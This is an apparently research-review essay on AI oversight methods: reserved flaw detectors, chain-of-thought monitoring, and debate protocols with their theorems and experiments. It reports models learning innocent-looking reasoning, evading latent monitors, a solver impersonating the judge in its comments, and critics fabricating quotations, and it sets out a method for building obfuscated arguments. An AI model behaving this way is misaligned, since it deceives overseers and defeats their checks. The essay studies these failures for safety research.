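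Reserved signals can also get into training by accident. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misconduct. If the grader that sets the reward also reads this reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks innocent. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, describe what developers should document before continuing a frontier training run. The guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

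This rule has proved difficult to follow. Graders saw the reasoning in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Anthropic has made similar mistakes more than once, and Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that they can leave a company radically misled by its own evaluations. The equivalent mistake with flaw scores would be to let the reserved discriminator's verdicts influence the training data, for example by using them to filter it.

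A reserved signal may deteriorate even if nobody trains on it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers studied how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write when they do reason in writing. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase control over the chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

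### Blind spots that detectors share

A reserved discriminator is useful only if it catches flaws that the training signal misses. Suppose two discriminators each catch 80 of 100 flaws, and training against one of them leaves only the kinds of flaw that it misses. What the other catches then depends on how far their misses overlap:

| | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the training signal misses | 20 | 20 |
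| Of these, flaws the reserved discriminator also misses | 4 | 12 |
| Reserved discriminator's catch rate before training | 80% | 80% |
| Its catch rate after training | 80% | 40% |

If the overseer assumes that the catch rate is still 80%, the estimated flaw rate will be too low. For example, if 20% of answers are flawed after training, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and the reserved discriminator misses many of the same flaws as the training signal, it might flag 16% of answers. The overseer would then calculate that only about 9% are flawed. Before training, the overseer needs to use answers with known ground truth to measure how often the reserved discriminator catches flaws that the training signal misses.

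The overlap can be large. In Zhou's experiments, judges that were not used in the reward, including some from other companies, also came to accept more of the policy's wrong answers.

### Training against one detector and measuring the others

People have proposed an experiment for misalignment detectors that would measure this overlap more systematically. Researchers would collect several methods of detecting a hidden behavior and train a model against one of them. They would then measure how much less often the model shows the behavior, and how much worse the other methods have become at detecting it when it still occurs.

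Suitable models already exist. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. Each model doesn't admit to its behavior when asked. How easily an automated investigator found the behavior depended heavily on the training method. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. An experiment that implants behaviors in only one way could therefore give misleading results about whether reserved detectors remain reliable.

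To adapt the experiment to flaw judgments, researchers could train a policy to make a known kind of mistake, such as letting test data leak into the training data when it designs experiments. They would then train it against one discriminator and check its answers against ground truth. The possible results are:

| Flaws after training | Other discriminators' catch rate on the remaining flaws | What it would mean |
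|---|---|---|
| Much rarer | Unchanged | Training worked and the reserve is still usable |
| Much rarer | Lower | Training worked, but the reserve now underestimates what is left |
| As common as before | Unchanged | The policy evades only the training signal, and the reserve reveals it |
| As common as before | Lower | The discriminators share blind spots, and the answers look better than they are |

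Zhou's results on hard mathematics problems belong in the last row. Evidence for the third row comes from probes. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports that evasion learned against one type of monitor was largely specific to that type. However, the training objective had encouraged this specificity, and evasion that develops naturally may carry over more to other types.

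*When should we train against a scheming monitor* suggests estimating R with the same kind of experiment, but warns that training might generalize differently in unmeasured situations. The reader who raised the problem of companies' incentives also doubts that researchers can currently find enough uncorrelated monitors to run the experiment.

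## Debate when neither side can locate the flaw

An overseer who can't check an answer could also have a second model argue against it. Debate, an oversight method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, has two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a codebase and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function on that input, and the reviewer objects to a single step, a call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production environment has a different version. The human judge only has to check which version is installed, not understand the whole change.

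Every move the reviewer makes in this example is a critique. Suppose instead that the reviewer thinks the change has a 0.9 probability of being flawed but can't say which function is at fault. The judge has nothing to check, so the author wins the debate. If the reviewer invents an objection, the author can refute it, and the judge may trust the code more as a result.

### The assumption that bad arguments have describable flaws

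Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* states the underlying assumption explicitly. He uses "defeater" to mean an explanation that defeats a proposal. An AI trained to argue against proposals could find a convincing argument against almost any of them, so he also assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own. In his words, there are "no indescribably bad arguments". He argues for this mainly by asking what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could explain.

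Demski proposes a scoring system based on this assumption. A debater gets 1 point for an objection that the judge finds decisive and loses 2 points when the opponent's objection succeeds. Conceding or making an objection that convinces nobody earns 0. A debater who can only report that something is wrong therefore does no better than one who concedes.

Even a debater who can name the flaw might do better to concede. If an honest objection has a 60% chance of convincing the judge, and the opponent has a 35% chance of defeating it with a false reply, objecting earns 0.6 − 2 × 0.35 = −0.1 on average. Demski concludes that this game favors honesty only if lying is more than twice as hard as telling the truth.

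Demski assumes that an explanation exists. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the debaters must also be powerful enough to find it. When a model judges an answer flawed without explaining why, either condition may have failed. If the flaw doesn't correspond to any human concept, there may be no explanation that the judge could follow. If the flaw is in a definite place but takes too much work to find, Demski's assumption is true but the debate still fails.

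### A hundred steps and one mistake

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that the second kind of failure occurs in practice. They had people debate physics questions before human judges and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win. For example, debaters could shift the meaning of an ambiguous statement later in the debate, so the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was under discussion.

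Obfuscated arguments still worked after all these changes. These are long arguments that both debaters know to be wrong, although neither can find the faulty step. Questioning a copy of the debater doesn't help much, because the copy doesn't know where the mistake is either.

Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 100-step argument in which exactly one step is wrong and the conclusion depends on every step. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but doesn't know which step is. They can truthfully say only that any given step has a 1% chance of being wrong.

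Now suppose the argument is sound and the dishonest debater is the one objecting. This debater can make the same reply, that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and one of them must be. The judge sees a long argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who claims it contains a mistake somewhere.

Checking a few steps hardly helps. If the judge starts out thinking that the two situations are equally likely and checks steps at random without finding a mistake, the chance that the argument is faulty falls slowly:

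| Steps checked, all of them sound | Chance that the argument is faulty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 44% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 90 | 9% |
| 99 | 1% |

These figures apply only to a judge who never makes mistakes. A judge who wrongly rejects one sound step in a hundred would find as many apparent flaws in a sound argument as a perfect judge would find in the faulty one. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favor the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

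The debate rules already let debaters state probabilities, with a logarithmic scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose the dishonest debater gives each step of the faulty argument a 99.99% chance of being right, the honest one gives it 99%, and the judge checks one step at random. In 99 debates out of 100, the step is sound and the dishonest debater gains about 0.01 points over the opponent, but in the other debate the dishonest debater loses 4.6 points relative to the opponent. The honest debater comes out about 0.04 points ahead on average, so the scoring rewards honesty over many debates with a perfect judge. But the outcome of a single debate is very weak evidence of who is right.

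### How debaters build such arguments

A dishonest debater doesn't need to know much to produce an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano describe roughly this method:

1. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would help your case if people assumed it was true.
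3. Argue that it is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Repeat.

After many repetitions, the debater is either defending a true claim or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and that these would be indistinguishable from honest ones.

Banning long arguments that need every step to hold could rule out honest arguments too. Two honest arguments from the experiments had about 30 claims each with less than half written out. Rejecting arguments that don't reflect how the debater reached its conclusion could also rule out honest ones, because an expert may know the answer through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, and then has to construct a different argument for the layperson. The same difficulty arises for a model that has learned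 to recognize flawed answers from many examples.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may only be able to trust an argument if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. They doubted that this covers many important decisions. For other decisions, people would need either a restricted class of arguments where debaters reliably find flaws, or a reason to trust what models have learned without verifying it by debate. Acting on a model's unexplained judgment that an answer is flawed is an example of trusting a model without that verification.

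### When finding the flaw means factoring a number

Number theory provides a clear example of a flaw that is easy to detect and hard to locate. If 8,633 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is something else, so 8,633 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 89 and 97. More reliable tests, such as Miller–Rabin, do the same for numbers hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

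A dishonest debater trying to show that 8,633 is prime can argue that it has no factor from 2 to 46 and none from 47 to 92. Together these claims would prove it, because any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which is just under 93 here. Since 8,633 isn't prime, one of the claims must be false, and for a number this small anyone can find out which.

Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits. The honest debater can prove that it has factors but can't say which half of the range of possible values contains the smaller one. A debater who always knew which half to challenge could find the factor by halving the range repeatedly, in about 1,000 rounds. So reliably locating the flaw in this argument amounts to factoring the number.

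They didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in the proof of a primality test are much easier to find than factors are. The opponent's failure to point to a mistake would then be evidence that the proof is sound, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would prove little. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference in difficulty, and mathematicians have sometimes believed faulty proofs for years.

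### Answering with probabilities

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents rules under which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form people could judge. For a software change, that would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works, not only the part in dispute.

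A year later, the same researchers proposed prover–estimator debate, which allows the second debater to be uncertain. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true and doesn't have to name a flaw. Alice then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong.

The current version works like this:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. A random draw according to Bob's probability gives "true" or "false", and Alice earns a small payment if it matches her answer.
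2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims. Both debaters have agreed on a rule that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. This lets him express beliefs such as "exactly one of these is false, but I don't know which".
5. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a verdict v on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Bob's earlier probability for the claim was p, Alice's payment is proportional to v − p if she said that p was too low, and to p − v if she said that it was too high. She gets nothing if she said that it was about right.
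6. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the new claim, with the probability that Bob has just given it, and the debate returns to step 2.
7. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The payments grow from round to round, so if Bob has misled everyone earlier, Alice can recover her losses in the round where he contradicts himself or the human judge contradicts him.

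### One round in numbers

In a short example debate, Alice splits the claim once and the human then judges one subclaim. The payments have weights of 1/16 for the first draw, 1/4 for the check on Bob's consistency and 1 for the human verdict.

Alice presents the faulty 100-step argument. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong, so he gives it a probability of 0, and Alice doesn't receive the first payment. He then reports that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each step has a 99% chance of being true. Every combination he considers possible contains a false step, so the random draw always gives a verdict of 0. This matches his earlier probability, and Alice earns nothing from the consistency check.

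She now has to pick a step. If she says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is sound and loses 0.99 when it is faulty. As she doesn't know where the mistake is, her expected payment is

$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

Saying "too high" reverses the signs and also gives 0. Bob has avoided losing without giving a critique, using only the sort of judgment that would lose him an ordinary debate.

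An honest Alice should earn more than this. The following table adds two sound arguments. One has 100 steps that all have to hold, and in the other the claim is that most studies support a drug, which 66 out of 99 do:

| Argument | What Bob does | Alice's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, 100 steps | Gives every step 99% | 0 |
| Sound, 100 steps | Tells the truth | 0.06 |
| Sound, 100 steps | Pretends that one unknown step is false | 0.01 |
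| Sound, 66 of 99 studies | Tells the truth | 0.06 |
| Sound, 66 of 99 studies | Pretends that there is no majority | 0.26 |

Bob wants Alice's payment to be as low as possible. With the studies, he does best by telling the truth. To deny that most of them support the drug, he has to claim that at least 17 of the 66 supporting studies don't. That lowers the average probability he gives those 66 by about 26 percentage points, and Alice can collect the difference when the human checks one. With the 100 steps, he does better by lying, because he can deny the whole conclusion while being wrong about each step by only one percentage point. Alice then earns hardly more for the sound argument than for the faulty one.

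### Stability and the theorem

Brown-Cohen and Irving call their condition for ruling out such lies stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the resulting answer to the claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. For an argument with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100. For a two-thirds majority, ρ is about 4, which is why the example uses powers of 1/4 as weights.

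Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate in which Alice splits claims d times:

- **Completeness.** If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, she can secure an expected payment of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average payment, over many questions, to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computation.

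The protocol is sound even when arguments are unstable, because Alice can't gain from an unstable argument that is wrong. She may also fail to gain from an unstable argument that is right, so the protocol gives up some correct answers to avoid accepting incorrect ones.

The rewards for honesty can be small. With ρ = 4 and three splits, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/256, or about 0.004. One who is right 60% of the time earns at most about 0.0023 plus η. Training has to respond to a difference of less than 0.002 points, while the last verdict alone can be worth almost a full point.

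The researchers also show that Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at any equilibrium where she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. For ε = 1%, this is more than 95%. But the result requires that the conditions on Alice's knowledge and on stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, which is one in 25,600 in this example.

### How Bob can do without the truth

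A debater who knew everything would give the faulty step a probability of 0 of being correct and every other step a probability of 1. Bob gives every step 99%, and Alice can't refute him because of computational indistinguishability, which means that no test she can carry out reveals a difference, on average, between random draws from his probabilities and the true answers. In the factoring example, if the factor seems equally likely to the debaters to be in either range, Bob can give each range a 50% chance. To show that he is wrong, Alice would have to do better than chance at guessing the range.

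The proof builds Bob's strategy through repeated corrections, starting with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. If Alice can tell these probabilities from the truth, a correction shifts them to remove that difference. After a limited number of corrections, she can no longer tell them apart. Bob can use Alice's abilities when he calculates his probabilities, so he could find any flaw that she could.

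This shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to get one. Nobody can run the construction, because each correction requires the true answers. The finished strategy would take reasonably little compute to use, but only if Alice makes a few subclaims at a time. The bound on its size contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. For a single split into 100 steps, as in the example above, the bound is far too large to guarantee a practical strategy.

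The first version of the proof contained an error. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to earlier ones. The corrected version uses the overall probability of each subclaim, and Bob now has to give probabilities for all the combinations. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

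### Objections to the protocol

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the original version of the protocol on the Alignment Forum. Beth Barnes, who had described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, gave the most important criticism there. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She had always seen the difficulty as telling certain honest arguments apart from dishonest ones. Rejecting everything that might be obfuscated is safe, but it also rejects those honest arguments.

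Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on a safety case for debate, asked why the result shouldn't count for more. He thought that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would learn something from a proof that such arguments threaten only completeness. Both points seem right, since the soundness result helps an overseer a lot if they mainly fear accepting a bad answer, but only a little if they need to use a correct answer that rests on a long chain of reasoning.

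Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She suspected that the honest debaters in her own experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. They would know this for the proof of the primality test, because mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a step is right. They have no comparable way to tell which range in the list contains a factor.

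When another reader, Thomas Kwa, asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes mentioned proofs in which every step must be correct. Irving replied that an argument must also be compact and that Alice must know the answers to her subclaims. Brown-Cohen and Irving had shown that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence. They left open how often such evidence is available and whether a judge could tell it was independent. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. It is hard to say what independent evidence would look like for a question about mathematical taste.

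A reader called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the numerical example, she could pick the faulty step, say that 99% is too high and earn 0.99. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same abilities, as copies of one model would, and that Bob might also need access to Alice's thoughts or context. He agreed that the guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model. An overseer who uses a small trusted model as Bob therefore can't rely on the guarantee.

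Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges. If people tend to rate pleasant-sounding claims as probable, Alice can choose subclaims that exploit this. Bob then loses whether he disagrees with the judge or contradicts himself. Irving called this a big issue and suggested that some protocols might tolerate some kinds of systematic error. He was particularly worried about using such methods to evaluate automated safety research, since people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work.

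### Sampling instead of estimating

The researchers who corrected the proof then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice answers each of her own subclaims. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a random subclaim to continue with. At the end, the human judge checks Alice's answer to the last subclaim.

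To choose the probabilities, Bob gives each subclaim a weight such that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights equals the ρ of the stability condition. He picks one subclaim, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her errors have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ, so he picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

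If 66 of 99 studies support the drug, each of the 66 needs a weight of only 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, a single error breaks the argument, so each step needs a weight of 1, for a total of 100. If Alice claims that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, the total is 50, so she loses under a limit of 4 even if her count is correct.

Over d levels, one run of the debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For three levels with 99 subclaims each and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking everything would take 970,299 human judgments.

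This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover–estimator debate. They apply to each question instead of the average over many, and each debater does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. Bob only needs to understand how the argument is structured, and doesn't need to know or even suspect which of Alice's answers are wrong.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. To be right at least 90% of the time, a judge needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d human judgments, even with an honest assistant and a view of the whole argument. For the argument with 100 steps, that is 80. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because ρ falls to 2 but reaching single steps takes seven levels, so the minimum becomes 0.8 × 2⁷, or about 102.

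This largely settles Barnes's objection for this kind of debate. If a model is certain that a 100-step argument contains a mistake but can't narrow down where, no set of rules lets the judge confirm that the mistake exists with a handful of checks. The judge would have to trust the model for some other reason, such as its record on arguments with known mistakes.

The result does not rule out methods that use more information about the problem or about how people judge. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) develop proofs by a single model with no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, these work if the computation can tolerate errors in a small share of the answers it relies on, or if those answers follow a certain algebraic pattern. The first condition is related to stability, and it is hard to imagine human judgment meeting the second.

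### Learning to play the estimator

These theorems describe what debaters would do at equilibrium, and training may not get them there. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that agents trained in prover–estimator games settled into degenerate strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, while others reached equilibria in which the debate conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that the right incentives at equilibrium don't reliably produce the right behavior under gradient-based training.

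Their paper builds on the 2025 version of the protocol, so the results might differ for the corrected one. But even in the corrected version, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's and must change as hers does, which is the most likely source of trouble. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her. The sampling protocol may be easier to train, since Bob's part is a calculation he can do the same way against any Alice.

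## Debate compared with the unexplained score

A flaw score and a debate will sometimes give an overseer conflicting verdicts on the same answer. Saunders and colleagues made an early comparison of the two in an appendix to their 2022 study. They considered a two-step debate in which a model writes an answer, a model writes a critique of it, and a person accepts the answer only if the critique is not helpful.

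The experiment used a model in place of the person, which made the idea easier to try out. The largest model wrote N critiques of an answer and gave each a helpfulness score, its probability that the critique was valid and helpful. The highest score counted against the answer. The other method used the critiqueability score, which the same model gave the answer directly. The test was how often each method identified the honest summary in pairs where a labeler had written the other summary to mislead.

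On this task, drawing more critiques made the helpfulness score more accurate, but the bare critiqueability score did better at every number of critiques tested. The gains from drawing more critiques also seemed to level off before the helpfulness score could catch up.

### Why the 2022 result may not generalize

One reason Saunders and colleagues give for caution is that the helpfulness score doesn't measure how serious a flaw is. In their published samples, a critique of the spelling of "principals" scored 0.730. A critique pointing out a summary's false claim about how a city was using a Navy hospital ship scored only slightly higher, at 0.779. They expected a model trained to predict severity to do better.

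The labels may also have favored the discriminator, since careless labeling mistakes harm it less than systematic ones. A critique that points out the flaw helps more when answers systematically mislead labelers.

Summaries are also fairly easy to judge directly. Saunders and colleagues suggest testing debate on a problem where judging an answer is much harder than checking a critique. Their example is a logical formula with two groups of true/false variables, x and y. An answer is a choice of x that is supposed to make the formula true for every possible y. A critique is a single y that makes it false, which anyone can check by evaluating the formula once. Confirming that an answer has no flaw, however, may mean trying every y. With 50 variables in y, there are about 10¹⁵ possibilities, and a discriminator would have to predict the result of searching them all.

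They also note that larger models might make debate work. But they expect debate to be harder to get started than having people review several critiques, because it needs a helpfulness model that is hard to fool.

### Debate, consultancy and the answer alone

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used much newer models and a judge weaker than the debaters. A strong model, the proposer, solved a task, and the judge labeled its answer correct or incorrect under different conditions:

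- **Answer alone.** The judge saw the task and the answer.
- **Consultancy.** The proposer also defended its answer, and nobody argued against it.
- **Debate.** A critic, a copy of the same strong model, decided whether it agreed with the answer. The proposer and critic then argued for two rounds.

The critic was free to agree, so no model had to defend a position it had rejected. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule that transforms colored grids. Software tests and hidden solutions determined which answers were correct.

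The researchers mainly compared debate with consultancy, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of debater and judge. For the other two, they found no clear effect and could rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points. One of the 14-point gains fell to 7 points with a simpler judge prompt.

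Their counts also allow a comparison between debate and the critic's bare verdict. Adding up both kinds of mistakes, wrong approvals and wrong rejections, gives these error rates in percent:

| Debaters and judge | Critic's own verdict | Judge, answer alone | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 11 | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 9 | 24 | 19 | 8 |
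| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 22 | 37 | 30 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B (code) | 20 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B (code) | 24 | 25 | 24 | 22 |

An overseer who accepted the critic's verdict would have been about as accurate as one who held a debate. In the first three rows, though, the debate brought a weaker judge to that accuracy, so the overseer didn't have to take the critic's word. The critic's verdict was better founded than the 2022 score because these critics could test a program on example inputs before taking a side.

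### When a judge makes use of the critic

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and where the judge checked what the critic said. They treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs of models.

One programming task was to build a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program being judged rejected only totals below n. With three points, the minimum is 5, so the program wrongly accepted 3 and 4. The judge without a critic reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the wrong minimum, the judge wrote a new input and found that the program failed on it.

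The gpt-oss judge wrongly rejected a similar objection. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct output was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge approved the program on the mistaken grounds that it had a special rule for zero.

This judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. So adding a critic can lead a judge to do less of its own checking. A version of Claude Opus classified the transcripts, and nobody had yet compared its classifications with a person's.

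Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. On the three pairs where debate helped, leaving out the later arguments changed at most 6% of verdicts. For the larger Qwen models, this cut the cost per task from about 6 cents to 2 cents.

A critic also adds less when the judge is better. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3, because the larger model was better at evaluating answers without a critic.

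Errors in the ground truth can distort such comparisons. In the researchers' earlier experiments on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, judges approved 90% of the answers labelled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. The researchers traced this to ambiguous specifications and faulty tests. Their later automated review found at least one problem in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

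### Debate as a training reward

Better labels at the start don't guarantee a better policy, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts serve as the reward.

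The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. In the baseline, the judge saw only the policy's solution. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic and argued against the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers to evaluate the policy in these runs, but not to train it.

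In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because an overseer without ground truth can't tell when to stop training.

Debate's peak was only slightly higher than the baseline's, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. A policy trained on the correct answers peaked at 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that policy. The debate figure comes from four runs, the baseline figure from three, and the figure for training on correct answers from one.

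#### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate training worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

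Training eventually taught the critic to object to almost every solution, even when its instructions were to confirm correct ones, because it received more reward for winning. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped with that judge but not with the standard one.

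Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues had a less favorable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy rose there too, but critics learned to win with spurious objections and exploitation of the judge got worse. A key difference is that Wells and colleagues used an easier set of problems, which their policy had largely mastered before training began. Kenton and colleagues think this is why that team limited how much the policy could reason.

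#### Recognizing an error and convincing the judge

Another experiment in the paper is closely related to the discrimination–critique gap. The researchers kept the solver fixed and trained the critic with the correct answers, using one of two rewards. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

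The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and Kenton and colleagues don't know the cause. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or it may have changed its decisions too rarely. In either case, a debate can end without the judge accepting that there is a flaw, even though the critic could have given the right verdict.

The judge's task may have made this harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and an answer can be correct despite a faulty step. Even after hearing a valid objection, the judge might have had to solve the problem independently.

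One version of the critic's instructions was a compromise between a critique and an unexplained score. If the critic could find no mistake, it had to tell the judge which part most needed checking and avoid calling the solution correct, since it might have missed a mistake.

In these experiments, debate worked better as a reward than a weak judge's unaided verdict. But nobody trained a policy on the stronger critic's verdict alone, so the experiments don't show whether debate is a better reward than a good discriminator's score.

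### Training a strong model on debate verdicts

Debate verdicts can also serve as labels for a discriminator. This builds on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model is fine-tuned on a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that it learns what the labels are meant to measure instead of copying their mistakes. The forum post *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* calls the two methods in its title "orthogonal approaches" to the same problem. Scalable oversight makes the overseer stronger, while weak-to-strong training tries to get more out of a weak overseer's labels.

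In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposes collecting people's judgments of debates and training the strongest available model to extend those judgments to new debates. He also suggests keeping one method for validation, for example by training a policy with scalable oversight and evaluating it with a weak-to-strong reward model. He warns that relying on generalization for tasks nobody can check involves a "leap of faith". He thinks superhuman models would probably know when people were taking it, and that this would be a natural time for the models to turn against them. At the time, his team hadn't studied whether a weak-to-strong reward model stays reliable when a policy is trained against it.

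Researchers have since combined the two methods in different ways. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a procedure for science questions in which two models argue for and against an answer, a weak model reads their final explanations and labels the answer, and a strong model trains on those labels. Kenton and colleagues report that Lang, Huang and Li (2025) instead fine-tuned the weak supervisor on data that strong debaters generated.

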